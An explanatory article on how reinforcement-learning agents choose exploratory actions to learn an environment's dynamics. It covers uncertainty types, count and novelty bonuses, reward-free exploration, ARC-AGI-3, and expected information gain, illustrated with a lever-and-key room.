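# Exploration for learning dynamics: how an agent chooses the experiences that test its model of an environment

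## What does it mean to explore in order to learn how an environment works?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by acting on an environment and observing what happens. The environment may be a board game, a simulated robot arm or a physical room. Usually the agent also receives a reward, a number that measures its progress on some task, and it learns to collect as much reward as possible. Many agents also learn a model that predicts what each action will do. They can use the model to try out plans in simulation before carrying them out in the environment, and they can keep it when the task changes.

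An agent that learns a model of its environment has to gather the experience for that model itself. Exploration means choosing actions for what they may reveal, while exploitation means using what the agent has already learned. Most agents explore to find reward. Exploration for learning dynamics is a narrower problem, in which the agent explores to improve its model. It must pick actions whose results would show that the model is wrong or incomplete, but most actions only confirm what the model already predicts.

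### States, actions and transitions

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes it as a loop in which the agent takes an action in the current state, and the environment moves to a next state and returns a reward.

A state is a full description of the environment at one moment. In a room with a tiled floor, a lever, a closed door, a key and a screen on the wall, the state records where the agent stands, whether it holds the key, whether the door is open and what the screen shows. An action is one of the moves available to the agent, such as stepping forward or pulling the lever. A transition, written (s, a, s′), is one unit of experience, made up of the state s, the action a and the state s′ that followed.

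An environment's dynamics are a function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The dynamics are deterministic if each action in each state can lead to only one next state. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. The agent can change its policy but not the dynamics, and its policy affects which transitions it sees. For example, if the agent follows a policy under which it never picks up the key, it will never see a transition in which it pulls the lever while holding the key.

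Agents often see less than the full state. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), whose system *Tycho* builds models of unfamiliar games while playing them, give the example of a scrolling game. The same move from two identical screens can lead to different next screens, because the camera is at different places in a larger world. An agent that treated the screen as the full state would conclude that the game behaves randomly.

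### Three forms of a dynamics model

A dynamics model, or world model, is the agent's learned stand-in for the dynamics. It takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. The simplest form is a table of counts: for each state and action, the agent records how often each next state has followed. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) contains a small predictor of this type, for an observation that can carry one of four labels. The predictor adds one to each count and normalises, so that after t observations a label seen N times has probability

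(N + 1) / (t + 4).

Before any data, each label has probability 1/4. If the first observation carries label 2, the probability of label 2 rises to 2/5 and that of each other label falls to 1/5. After 90 observations, all of label 2, its probability is 91/94, or about 0.968. The 91st observation of label 2 raises it by 0.0003, whereas the first raised it by 0.15. Tables of this kind suit small environments. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that they become infeasible when the states are very numerous or continuous, because almost every state the agent meets would be new to it.

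A neural network avoids that difficulty by generalising. Training adjusts the network's weights until its predicted next states are close to the recorded ones, which makes model learning an ordinary supervised learning problem. However, the network returns a prediction for every state and action, including those far from anything in its training data, and the prediction alone does not show how much data it is based on.

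The third form is a program, ordinary source code that computes the next state. In Tycho the model is a Python program with four required functions. One sets up a level's state from its first picture, another updates the state after an action, a third draws the state as a picture, and the last determines whether the player has won, lost or neither. A person can read such a model and fix one line without changing the rest. It can also be tested exactly against recorded transitions. Seo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Baba in Wonderland*, say that a program explains a transition (s, a, s′) if it runs on (s, a) without failing and returns exactly s′. Any recorded transition that the program gets wrong is a counterexample, and *OPINE-World* (2026) uses each counterexample to search for the next candidate program.

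Such a program is a specific hypothesis about the dynamics, and an observed transition can contradict it. An agent may hold several hypotheses at once and give each a probability.

### Uncertainty that data can remove, and uncertainty that it cannot

An agent may be unable to predict an outcome because the environment is random, which is called aleatoric uncertainty, or because the agent lacks knowledge, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin and a word. Someone tossing a fair coin cannot predict whether it will land heads or tails, however much they study it. Someone who knows no Swahili is just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up in a dictionary.

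Information theory puts numbers on the difference. The entropy H of an unknown outcome measures how uncertain it is, in bits; an even choice between two possibilities is one bit. Let Y be the outcome the agent is about to see, and let J be whatever the agent does not know about how the environment works. Then

H(Y) = H(Y | J) + I(J; Y).

The first term on the right, the aleatoric part, is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the agent knew J. The second term, the epistemic part, is the mutual information between J and Y. The total uncertainty is one bit for both the coin and the Swahili word. Fully knowing the coin's mechanism removes none of that uncertainty, so the epistemic part is zero, whereas knowing the language removes all the uncertainty about the word, so the epistemic part is one bit.

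Dynamics models can represent randomness in the environment separately from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018), each neural network outputs the parameters of a probability distribution over next states instead of a single next state, and the width of that distribution represents the environment's randomness. An ensemble of these networks represents the epistemic uncertainty. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that epistemic uncertainty can exist even when the environment is not random. For example, an agent in a fully deterministic room is still uncertain what a lever does if it has not tried it.

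The coin example makes the line between the two kinds look more fixed than it is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show a classification problem in which two groups of points overlap, so the label of a point in the shared region looks random. Measuring one more feature separates the groups and removes the apparent randomness. Similarly, suppose the lever works only for an agent holding the key, but the agent's description of the state leaves out the key. The lever will then open the door on some pulls and not on others, and the agent will attribute the difference to chance, when it comes from a gap in its own description.

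The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty also rests on an unstated assumption about where the data come from. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) gives the common version, in which epistemic uncertainty vanishes in the limit of infinite data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case where it does not. A learner could take observations at two places. At the first, every observation is a fair coin flip. At the second, every observation equals a hidden bit J, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner has data only from the first place and has to predict what it would see at the second. Its uncertainty is one bit, all of it epistemic, because anyone who knew J could predict perfectly. A billion more coin flips would not reduce this uncertainty, but one observation from the second place would remove it. Young therefore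 splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only data from elsewhere would remove.

This matters for exploration because the policy determines where the data come from. An agent that rarely visits the second place does learn J eventually, but slowly. If it goes there on one step in a hundred, it still has a 37% chance of knowing nothing about J after a hundred steps. Young proves more generally that the number of samples needed grows in inverse proportion to how often the policy visits the place that matters.

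### Intrinsic reward

A learning algorithm that maximises reward can be made to explore by rewarding it for exploring. An intrinsic reward is a score that the agent computes from its own experience or model and then tries to maximise. An extrinsic reward comes with the task, such as points in a game. Aubret and colleagues compare the two to students doing the same mathematics homework, one out of interest and the other for the grade. They add that an extrinsic reward is a fixed function of the environment, whatever the agent has experienced. Intrinsic rewards usually change as the agent learns, so the same transition can earn a large reward early in training and almost none later.

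*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) names two common examples of intrinsic reward. One is based on prediction error, the difference between what the agent's model predicted and what happened. The other is based on visit counts and discourages the agent from returning to the same states. A typical count bonus is one divided by the square root of the count, so a state visited 4 times gives a bonus of 1/2 and a state visited 100 times gives 1/10.

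Most systems combine the two sources of reward as a weighted sum,

r = α · r_int + β · r_ext,

where the designer chooses the weights α and β. With β at zero the agent explores on intrinsic reward alone. That is one way to carry out reward-free exploration, in which an agent collects experience before anyone has set it a task. An intrinsic reward is always a stand-in, though. The designer wants a better model and pays for surprise or for rarely visited states in the hope that these lead there, and an agent that maximises the payment may do so without improving the model at all.

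### A thousand transitions against one

Suppose an agent's model is a deterministic program that correctly reproduces every recorded transition. The agent takes another thousand steps and the program predicts them all, so the dataset grows but the program stays the same. On the next step, the program predicts that a block will slide, but the block stays put. That one error shows that the program is wrong and needs revision, despite its thousand correct predictions.

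Most of the following discussion of exploration depends on this difference between enlarging a dataset and changing a model. Seo and colleagues require the agent to collect transitions that expose gaps in its current hypothesis, not merely add to its data. Their system, Alice, revises its program only when it encounters a transition the program can't explain. It accepts the revision only if the new program explains that transition and every transition the old program explained. The thousand routine transitions help here because they rule out careless repairs. But many of them would rule out the same repairs, so a much smaller varied set would do nearly as well.

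The contrast is weaker for probabilistic models. If the table of counts holds 90 observations of label 2 and the next observation has label 3, the probability of label 3 rises from 1/94 to 2/95, and label 2 still has a probability of about 0.96. That observation would refute a deterministic program that always predicted label 2, but under the table it is only a rare event. A model of a random screen is even harder to refute. If it gives each of 16 patterns a probability of 1/16, no single pattern contradicts it, and only a long run of uneven results could.

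An agent can also learn from a transition that its model predicted correctly. If it holds two hypotheses and predicts with the more probable one, the other may have predicted the same transition wrongly. The agent then keeps the same model but becomes more certain of it. A transition is therefore useful to such an agent if it could be evidence against any hypothesis the agent still considers possible.

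### ARC-AGI-3, where every action counts

Exploration would be easy if the agent had unlimited actions, since it could try everything. Lehmann and colleagues describe each transition as giving the agent evidence but also using up an action that it cannot get back. They run their tests on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 unfamiliar games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation published in 2026. According to the foundation's report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 25 of the games are public, and the foundation holds back the other 110 for testing.

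Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win, and the games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols that might offer clues. The player has to work out the dynamics and the goal by acting. The games are turn-based, so the difficulty is in the reasoning rather than in reacting quickly.

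The score, relative human action efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need. If people finish a level in h actions and the system finishes it in a actions, the level score is (h/a)², with a ceiling of 1.15. In the examples in ARC Prize's documentation, people take 10 actions, and a system that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. The game score is the average of the level scores weighted by level number, and a system that completes only the first four levels of a five-level game can score at most 66.7%.

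The human figure comes from members of the public who played each game once, without practice, at a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. The organisers first used the second-best player on each level as the baseline, then switched to the median player because they found that one lucky early choice could otherwise decide a score.

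The benchmark counts the actions a player spends finding out how a game works together with those spent winning it, but it does not count reasoning, running code or simulating moves inside a model. The score therefore favours a system that learns a lot from few transitions. It measures the accuracy of the model only indirectly, because a player can win a level without accurately modelling the parts of the game that the level does not require. When the benchmark appeared, the leading AI systems scored below 1%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% in one of the two set-ups that ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes.

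### The lever room

The games of ARC-AGI-3 are too large to work through by hand, but the room with the lever is small enough. The agent has crossed one floor tile 90 times, always with the same result. It has watched the screen long enough for its model to give each of the 16 patterns a probability of 1/16, which is correct. It has never pulled the lever. Two hypotheses about the lever remain, and the agent gives each a probability of one half:

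- H1: the lever alone opens the door.
- H2: the lever opens the door only if the agent holds the key.

One of the two possibilities is true. The key is within reach, the door is shut, and the agent gets no reward for opening it. The agent can take only one action, chosen from four.

| Action | Experience so far | Result if H1 is true | Result if H2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Cross the familiar tile | 90 crossings | The agent reaches the other side | The agent reaches the other side |
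| B. Look at the screen | Known to be random | One of 16 patterns, each equally likely | One of 16 patterns, each equally likely |
| C. Pull the lever without the key | None | The door opens | The door stays shut |
| D. Pull the lever with the key | None | The door opens | The door opens |

The room has the same structure as Young's two places, because the agent could cross the tile and watch the screen for a year without learning anything about the key. An agent trying to build a correct model of the room needs to find the most useful of the four actions, and its choice depends on the signal it uses to score them.

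## Why is neither task reward nor wide coverage enough?

Suppose we now put a prize behind the door in the lever room and reward the agent for reaching it. Pulling the lever with the key in hand opens the door under both hypotheses, so the agent picks up the key, pulls the lever and collects the prize. It does the same on every later visit because that route earns the reward. After a thousand visits its model predicts the route perfectly, but the agent still cannot tell whether the lever works without the key.

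A task reward generally draws the agent back to places where it has found reward, so its model becomes accurate there and stays untested elsewhere. Following a plan to reach the reward can expose a mistake in the model, such as predicting that a door will open when it stays shut, but only if the mistake lies on the planned route. Gaps elsewhere do no harm until the task changes. If someone moves the key to a far corner, for example, the agent will cross the room to fetch it, even though it may not need it.

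Tasks change often in practice. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that designers usually adjust a reward by trial and error until the agent behaves as they want. An agent that collects fresh data for each version repeats much of the same exploration.

Reward also gives little direction when it is rare. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must cross rooms full of traps, and rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report that an agent pressing buttons at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

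### The case for learning only what the task needs

If the task will not change, most of the environment may not be worth learning. *An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mehta, Paria and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of controlling plasma in a fusion reactor, where simulating 200 milliseconds of plasma can take an hour. When simulation is this slow, there is little reason to learn how the plasma behaves in states that a good controller would never enter.

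Their agent may query the simulator at any state and action it likes, without having to travel there. It knows the reward but not the dynamics. It chooses the query that is expected to tell it most about the optimal trajectory, written τ*, which is the sequence of states that the best policy would pass through. The method, called BARL, repeats these steps:

1. Fit a probabilistic model to the transitions collected so far, so that the agent can draw several complete versions of the dynamics that all agree with the data.
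2. Plan the best trajectory under each version.
3. For each candidate query (s, a), compute the uncertainty about the next state, and subtract the average uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew one of the planned trajectories.
4. Query the candidate with the largest difference, and add the result to the data.

With D for the data so far, the score in step 3 is

EIG(s, a) = H[s′ | s, a, D] − average over τ* of H[s′ | s, a, τ*, D].

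A query scores high if its result is uncertain and would help identify the best route. In the lever room, the score depends on the key's role in the task. If the reward favours speed and fetching the key takes time, the best route under H1 skips the key and the best route under H2 includes it. Pulling the lever without the key then shows which route is best. If the agent already holds the key, both hypotheses give the same route, so the test does not help with the task.

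Mehta and colleagues compared BARL with several alternatives on five control problems. The table gives the median number of transitions each method needed to match a planner given the true dynamics. Like BARL, the "whole dynamics" method can query anywhere, but it picks the point where its prediction is most uncertain, whatever the task. The "task-driven" method uses the same kind of model as BARL and collects data by acting on its current plans. The last column is for the neural-network ensemble from *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*.

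| Problem | BARL | Whole dynamics | Task-driven | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path between lava pools | 11 | 41 | 41 | 600 |
| Pendulum | 16 | 46 | 46 | 5,200 |
| Cartpole | 91 | 121 | 161 | 1,625 |
| Plasma pressure | 96 | not solved | 36 | 300 |
| Robot arm | 251 | not solved | 751 | 700 |

The comparison with the "whole dynamics" method is the cleanest, because both it and BARL could query anywhere. The methods in the last two columns had to reach each state by acting, a handicap unrelated to the criterion. Even so, task-driven collection beat BARL on the plasma problem, using 36 transitions to BARL's 96.

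On the robot arm, BARL's model predicted much worse than the "whole dynamics" model on points drawn at random from the whole space. It predicted much better on the points that the planner used, and it solved the task while the other model did not. So a model can be less accurate overall but more useful for a particular task. However, BARL needs to know the task in advance, and it is slow because it runs the planner on each sampled version of the dynamics in every round.

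### Collecting data before the task is known

Jin and colleagues study the opposite situation, in which the agent explores before it knows its task. Their environment has S states and A actions, each episode lasts H steps, and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1.

In the exploration phase, the agent plays K episodes without any reward and records the transitions. In the planning phase, it can no longer act. It receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and must use its records to compute a policy whose total reward is within ε of the best possible. The goal is to make K as small as possible.

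Some states are nearly impossible to reach, so no agent could collect much data there. Jin and colleagues call a state δ-significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. In their example, one state has no route leading to it, and the best policy reaches another only once in a million episodes. If δ is one in a hundred thousand, the agent can ignore both, because states it can almost never reach have little effect on its total reward.

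The exploration phase has two parts. First the agent learns how to get everywhere:

1. Pick a state s and a step h, and invent a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise.
2. Run an existing reinforcement learning algorithm on this invented reward for N₀ episodes. It learns policies that reach s at step h about as often as possible.
3. Change those policies so that, on arriving in s, they pick an action uniformly at random. This makes sure that the data include every action.
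4. Repeat for every state and every step, and keep all the policies.

Then the agent plays N more episodes, each with a policy drawn at random from the collection, and keeps those transitions as its dataset. To plan, it builds a table of counts from the dataset and runs a standard planner on it with whatever reward it is given.

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of episodes is at most

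H⁵S²A/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε.

The first term is the number of episodes needed to collect the dataset, and the second is the number needed to learn the routes. Jin and colleagues also prove that every algorithm with this guarantee needs at least on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes in the worst case. For a reward known in advance, the corresponding figure is SAH²/ε², so preparing for every possible reward increases it by a factor of S. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.25, the figures are 640,000 episodes for one known reward and 64 million for all rewards, before constants and logarithms.

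The proof of the lower bound shows where the factor comes from. It uses an environment in which each action from a single state leads at random to one of many final states, all with nearly equal probability. An agent that knows which final states give reward only needs to learn how often each action leads to those, but if any set of final states might give reward, it has to learn the probability of reaching each one under every action. In the proof, an adversary can try an unlimited number of reward functions. Jin and colleagues leave open whether a single reward function, fixed in advance but hidden during exploration, would require as much data.

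*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) later gave an algorithm that needs about S²A/ε² episodes, where ε is now a share of the total reward. This number matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors and hardly depends on episode length. For environments with too many states to list, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the table with a model that generalizes to similar states. When the agent may sample any state and action, it picks the pair where the model is most uncertain.

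The guarantee covers plans but not the accuracy of every prediction. Jin and colleagues prove that, for any policy and any reward, the estimated model gives nearly the right total reward from the starting states, but they note that its probabilities need not be close to the true ones for every state and action. The model may be entirely wrong about a state that the agent reaches once in a million episodes. Ignoring such a state is reasonable for planning, but someone who wants to know how the environment works might need it to show that a rule is false.

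### Making the model's accuracy the objective

Tarbouriech, Shekhar and colleagues (2020), in *Active Model Estimation in Markov Decision Processes*, judge exploration by the accuracy of the model instead of the quality of the plans. For each state and action, they add up the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities of all next states. They consider both the average and the maximum of this error over all state-action pairs. A small maximum also gives near-optimal plans for any reward, so a model that is accurate everywhere is at least as useful as a reward-free dataset. The reverse does not hold, because a reward-free dataset need not give an accurate model of states the agent cannot reach.

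For a model built from counts, they bound the error at a pair (s, a) that the agent has visited T times by a multiple of

V(s, a) / √(T + 1) + S / (T + 1).

Here V(s, a) is the noise of the transition. It is zero if the next state is certain and grows as more next states become possible and their probabilities become more equal. The bound depends on this noise as well as on the number of visits, so the agent should visit noisy state-action pairs more often than quiet ones. Uniform coverage is therefore the wrong target whenever the noise differs between pairs.

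The first algorithm, FW-ModEst, works in rounds. In each round, it estimates the noise from the data and computes how much one more visit to each pair would lower the bound. It then plans a policy using these amounts as rewards and follows it for a while before starting the next round. The second, Weighted-MaxEnt, is a simpler rule that spreads visits widely and gives noisy pairs extra weight.

They compared both methods with uniform coverage in two small environments. The first is a wheel, where a spin from the centre lands at random on the ring and moves around the ring are deterministic. The second is a chain of 12 states, where some actions move the agent to a random state. With two million samples allocated in each method's ideal proportions, the average error on the wheel was 0.0010 for uniform coverage and 0.0005 for both new methods. On the chain, it was 0.0042 for uniform coverage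 and about 0.0029 for the new methods. When the agent had to learn the proportions as it went, Weighted-MaxEnt did best.

Despite these gains, the objective has an odd consequence in the lever room. An agent that estimates the screen's 16 probabilities by counting needs many looks to get them all right, but it can learn the lever's deterministic outcome from one pull. Because the screen has the most noise, the agent visits it most often. Each look does improve the estimates, so this time is not wasted by the standard that Tarbouriech and colleagues set. They acknowledge, however, that if the objective is the maximum error, one very noisy and otherwise uninteresting state-action pair could take up most of the agent's time.

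A table of counts also can't connect one pair with another. H1 and H2 are rules about the lever, and a single observation can refute either of them. In a table, however, pulling the lever with the key and pulling it without the key are separate entries, and nothing learned about one changes the other.

### Rewarding novelty

Most practical systems leave the model's error aside and reward the agent for going where it has rarely been. The standard form for small environments adds a bonus to the usual planning equation. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, give it as

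V(s) = max over a of [ R̂(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] + β / √N(s, a) ],

where V(s) is the value of state s, R̂ is the average reward seen so far, γ discounts later rewards, the expectation uses the estimated dynamics, and N(s, a) counts how often the agent has taken action a in state s. The square root has a statistical reason. The margin of error on an estimated average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the bonus is roughly proportional to how wrong the estimates could be. This is why a plain count can carry guarantees, and why it works well as a signal when each pair really is a separate unknown.

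Counts fail on a video game for the same reason that tables do. Bellemare and colleagues replace them with pseudo-counts. They train a density model, which gives each screen a probability according to how familiar it looks. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and ρ′ its probability after training on it once more. The pseudo-count is

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If the model only counts, the formula returns the ordinary count. A screen seen 3 times in 10 has ρ = 3/10 and ρ′ = 4/11, which gives N̂ = 3. A model that generalises gives a positive pseudo-count to a new screen that resembles old ones. In Montezuma's Revenge, where most earlier agents had scored close to zero, an agent with this bonus learned to pass through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames.

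Bellemare and colleagues prove that the bonus is at least as large as the density model's information gain from a screen, up to a constant. But the density model only represents how often screens appear and does not predict what an action does, so the result does not carry over to learning the dynamics.

Random network distillation, from Burda and colleagues, produces a similar signal without a density model. It uses two neural networks. The target network has fixed random weights and turns each observation into an arbitrary list of numbers. The predictor network trains on the agent's observations to produce the same numbers. The bonus is the predictor's error, which is small on observations like those it has trained on and large on unfamiliar ones.

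An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next state can get stuck watching something random. This arrangement avoids that problem because the correct answer is a fixed function of the observation, so randomness in the environment does not make it impossible to predict. On Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues report a mean score of 8,152. The same learning algorithm scored 2,497 without a bonus and 400 with a bonus for errors in predicting the next state, and an average human scored 4,753. One run without any game reward found 21 rooms.

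*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) notes that random network distillation gives uneven bonuses across states at the start of training, before the agent has seen any of them. It reduces this by using a random distribution of targets instead of a single one. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus also did too little to make the agent plan ahead in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. The level has four keys and six doors, each key opens one door, and the last room lies behind two of the doors, so the agent has to save keys by leaving easier doors shut. The bonus for saving them was too small, so the agent did this only rarely, and by accident.

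The remaining approach sets a target for the whole pattern of visits. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, look for a policy that makes the distribution d over visited states as even as possible, by maximising its entropy

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s).

If an agent spends 70% of its time in one state and 10% in each of three others, its state visits have an entropy of about 1.36 bits. Equal time in each state would give 2 bits, the maximum for four states. Hazan and colleagues' algorithm keeps a collection of policies and draws one at random for each run. In every round it estimates how often the collection visits each state, gives rarely visited states a higher reward, plans a new policy for that reward, and adds it to the collection with a small weight. In the example, each rare state earns −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.3, and the common one earns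 about 0.5. Hazan and colleagues prove that the collection approaches the maximum entropy. The number of rounds in their guarantee grows in proportion to the number of states.

Jin and colleagues calculate that data from this method would also support planning for any reward, but that the number of samples needed would grow with the fifth power of S, compared with the square of S for their own algorithm.

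### The lever room under a count bonus

The four actions in the lever room are easy to score with counts. Bellemare and colleagues add 0.01 to the count so that an untried action does not give an infinite bonus. The table uses this version of the bonus with β = 1, for an agent that has looked at the screen 400 times.

| Action | Times tried | Bonus | Separates H1 from H2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Cross the familiar tile | 90 | 0.11 | No |
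| B. Look at the screen | 400 | 0.05 | No |
| C. Pull the lever without the key | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| D. Pull the lever with the key | 0 | 10 | No |

The bonus correctly steers the agent away from the tile and the screen. But it gives C and D the same score, even though only trying C would distinguish the hypotheses, because it depends on how often the agent has tried each option, which is zero for both, and not on what the hypotheses predict.

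The tie hardly matters in this room. If the agent happens to choose D, the bonus for D drops to about 1 and the agent tries C next, one action late. The delay grows with the number of untried actions. If fifty untried actions were tied and only one separated the hypotheses, the agent would need 25.5 attempts on average to find it, while an agent that used its hypotheses to choose would need one.

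Methods that reward new states rather than untried actions do worse here. The agent has never seen the door open. D is certain to show it that and C has an even chance, so a bonus for new observations favours D. If H2 is true, pulling the lever without the key leaves the room unchanged. An agent that maximises the entropy of visited states gains nothing from that action, even though seeing the door stay shut would refute H1. Tarbouriech and colleagues argue more generally that a learner of dynamics should spread its visits over pairs of states and actions, because covering the states alone is not enough.

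### The case for trying everything

One strong result supports plain coverage. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a player for the preview version of ARC-AGI-3, which had six games with 52 levels in total. The player does no learning. As it plays, it draws a map of each level, where each point is a distinct picture of the game and each arrow is an action that led from one picture to another.

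The program divides each picture into patches of a single colour and covers anything that looks like a status bar, because a step counter would otherwise make every picture unique. It then computes a short code for the picture so that it can recognise a state it has seen before. In games played by clicking, it clicks on patches instead of single cells, which cuts the 4,096 possible clicks to a manageable number. It uses size, shape and colour to sort the patches into five groups by how likely they are to be buttons.

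The rule for choosing an action is short:

1. If the current state has untested actions in the likeliest groups, try one of them at random.
2. Otherwise, take the shortest known path to a state that has such an action.
3. If no reachable state has one, admit the next group of less likely actions and start again.

In eight-hour runs, the graph player solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels, 14 in the public games and 16 in the private ones. With a limit of 4,000 actions per game, it solved 19, while a player that acted at random solved 9, 6 of them in the private games. A system in which the language model GPT-4.1 wrote code to play solved 5 private levels. In the official evaluation, a bug made the graph player repeat actions that reset the game, so it solved only 12 private levels, but it still came third.

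The method works because it suits these games. They are deterministic, so trying an action once in a state shows what it will always do there. This avoids the repeated sampling that makes the bounds of Jin and colleagues so large. Apart from some later levels, the whole state is visible, so the image on the screen identifies it. Many levels are also small enough for a program that acts ten times a second to search, and the budget allowed up to 96,000 actions per game. The player needs no idea of what any object is for, so a wrong idea cannot mislead it.

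The map also matters. Rudakov and colleagues' player solved 4 levels of one private game when it preferred untested actions in its current state but had no map. With the map, it solved 7, since it could go back to states that still had untested actions.

The number of actions needed for complete coverage grows in proportion to the number of states, which can grow very quickly with the size of a level. A level with 10 independent switches, each of which turns one light on or off, has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states with 10 actions in each, so complete coverage takes at least 10,240 actions. With 13 switches it takes at least 106,496, more than the whole budget. An agent that could form the rule "each switch controls its own light" would need about 13 presses to check it. The graph player cannot form rules, so it has no prediction for an action it has not yet tried in a particular state, however many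 arrows it has drawn.

The results fit this account. The player did well where the objects that stood out were the ones that mattered. It failed from the sixth level of one game and the third level of another onward, where there were too many states. Rudakov and colleagues add that it would also fail in a game with randomness or hidden state. For example, a screen that randomly showed one of 16 patterns would multiply the number of pictures by 16 without adding anything to learn.

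The preview counted solved levels and used the number of actions only to break ties. RHAE, the score of the full benchmark, penalises extra actions heavily, and *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) analyses the resulting trade-off between exploring a level and solving it quickly. Exhaustive search scores close to zero under RHAE. If people finish a level in 50 actions and a graph player takes 5,000, the graph player scores 0.01%. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how the ARC Prize Foundation's designers build the same kind of map for their own levels to estimate how likely a player is to win by chance.

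The comparison with GPT-4.1 is also out of date. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the full benchmark in ARC Prize's standard set-up, which lets a model carry its own notes forward. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with a special set-up. A player that tries everything cannot come near that score on levels where people leave most possibilities untried.

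## How much would a single transition teach?

The count bonus was the same for pulling the lever with the key and without it, because the bonus doesn't depend on what the hypotheses predict. An agent can instead score an action by how much it expects the result to change its probabilities for H1 and H2.

The measure is older than reinforcement learning. Lindley (1956) introduced it in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. He represented the experimenter's prior knowledge as probabilities over the possible answers and used entropy to measure how much the experiment narrows them down. MacKay (1992) applied the same idea to a learning program that chooses its own data, in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*.

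### Two forms of the same quantity

Let θ be a hypothesis about the dynamics and D the transitions observed so far. The agent gives each hypothesis a probability p(θ | D), and the entropy of this distribution is H[θ | D].

When the agent sees a new transition, it updates by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed next state, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The agent has to choose its action before it knows the next state, however, so it averages over all the next states it considers possible:

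EIG(s, a) = H[θ | D] − average over s′ of H[θ | D, s, a, s′].

This is the expected information gain, the average drop in uncertainty about the hypotheses. Calculating it in this form is laborious, because the agent has to work out a new set of probabilities for every possible result of every action. Bayes' rule offers a shortcut. Written as a ratio, it is

p(θ | D, s, a, s′) / p(θ | D) = p(s′ | s, a, θ) / p(s′ | s, a, D).

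Take the logarithm of both sides and average over every combination of hypothesis and next state, weighting each combination by its probability. The left side becomes the expected drop in entropy over the hypotheses. The right side becomes a difference between two entropies of the next state, so

EIG(s, a) = H[s′ | s, a, D] − average over θ of H[s′ | s, a, θ].

The two forms are equal because mutual information is symmetric, as Aubret and colleagues note. On average, observing the next state reduces uncertainty about the hypothesis as much as knowing the hypothesis would reduce uncertainty about the next state.

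The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about what will happen. If the agent is already certain of the result, this term is zero and so is the score. The second term is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the right hypothesis. Subtracting it leaves the epistemic part. An action scores high only if the hypotheses make definite predictions that differ, which is why *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) describes the same quantity as disagreement. The score that Mehta and colleagues used to find the best route also has this form, with the route in place of the hypothesis.

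### The lever room in bits

The agent gives H1 and H2 a probability of one half each. The table applies the second form to its four actions.

| Action | Entropy of the predicted result | Average entropy if the agent knew the hypothesis | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Cross the familiar tile | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| B. Look at the screen | 4 bits | 4 bits | 0 bits |
| C. Pull the lever without the key | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
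| D. Pull the lever with the key | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

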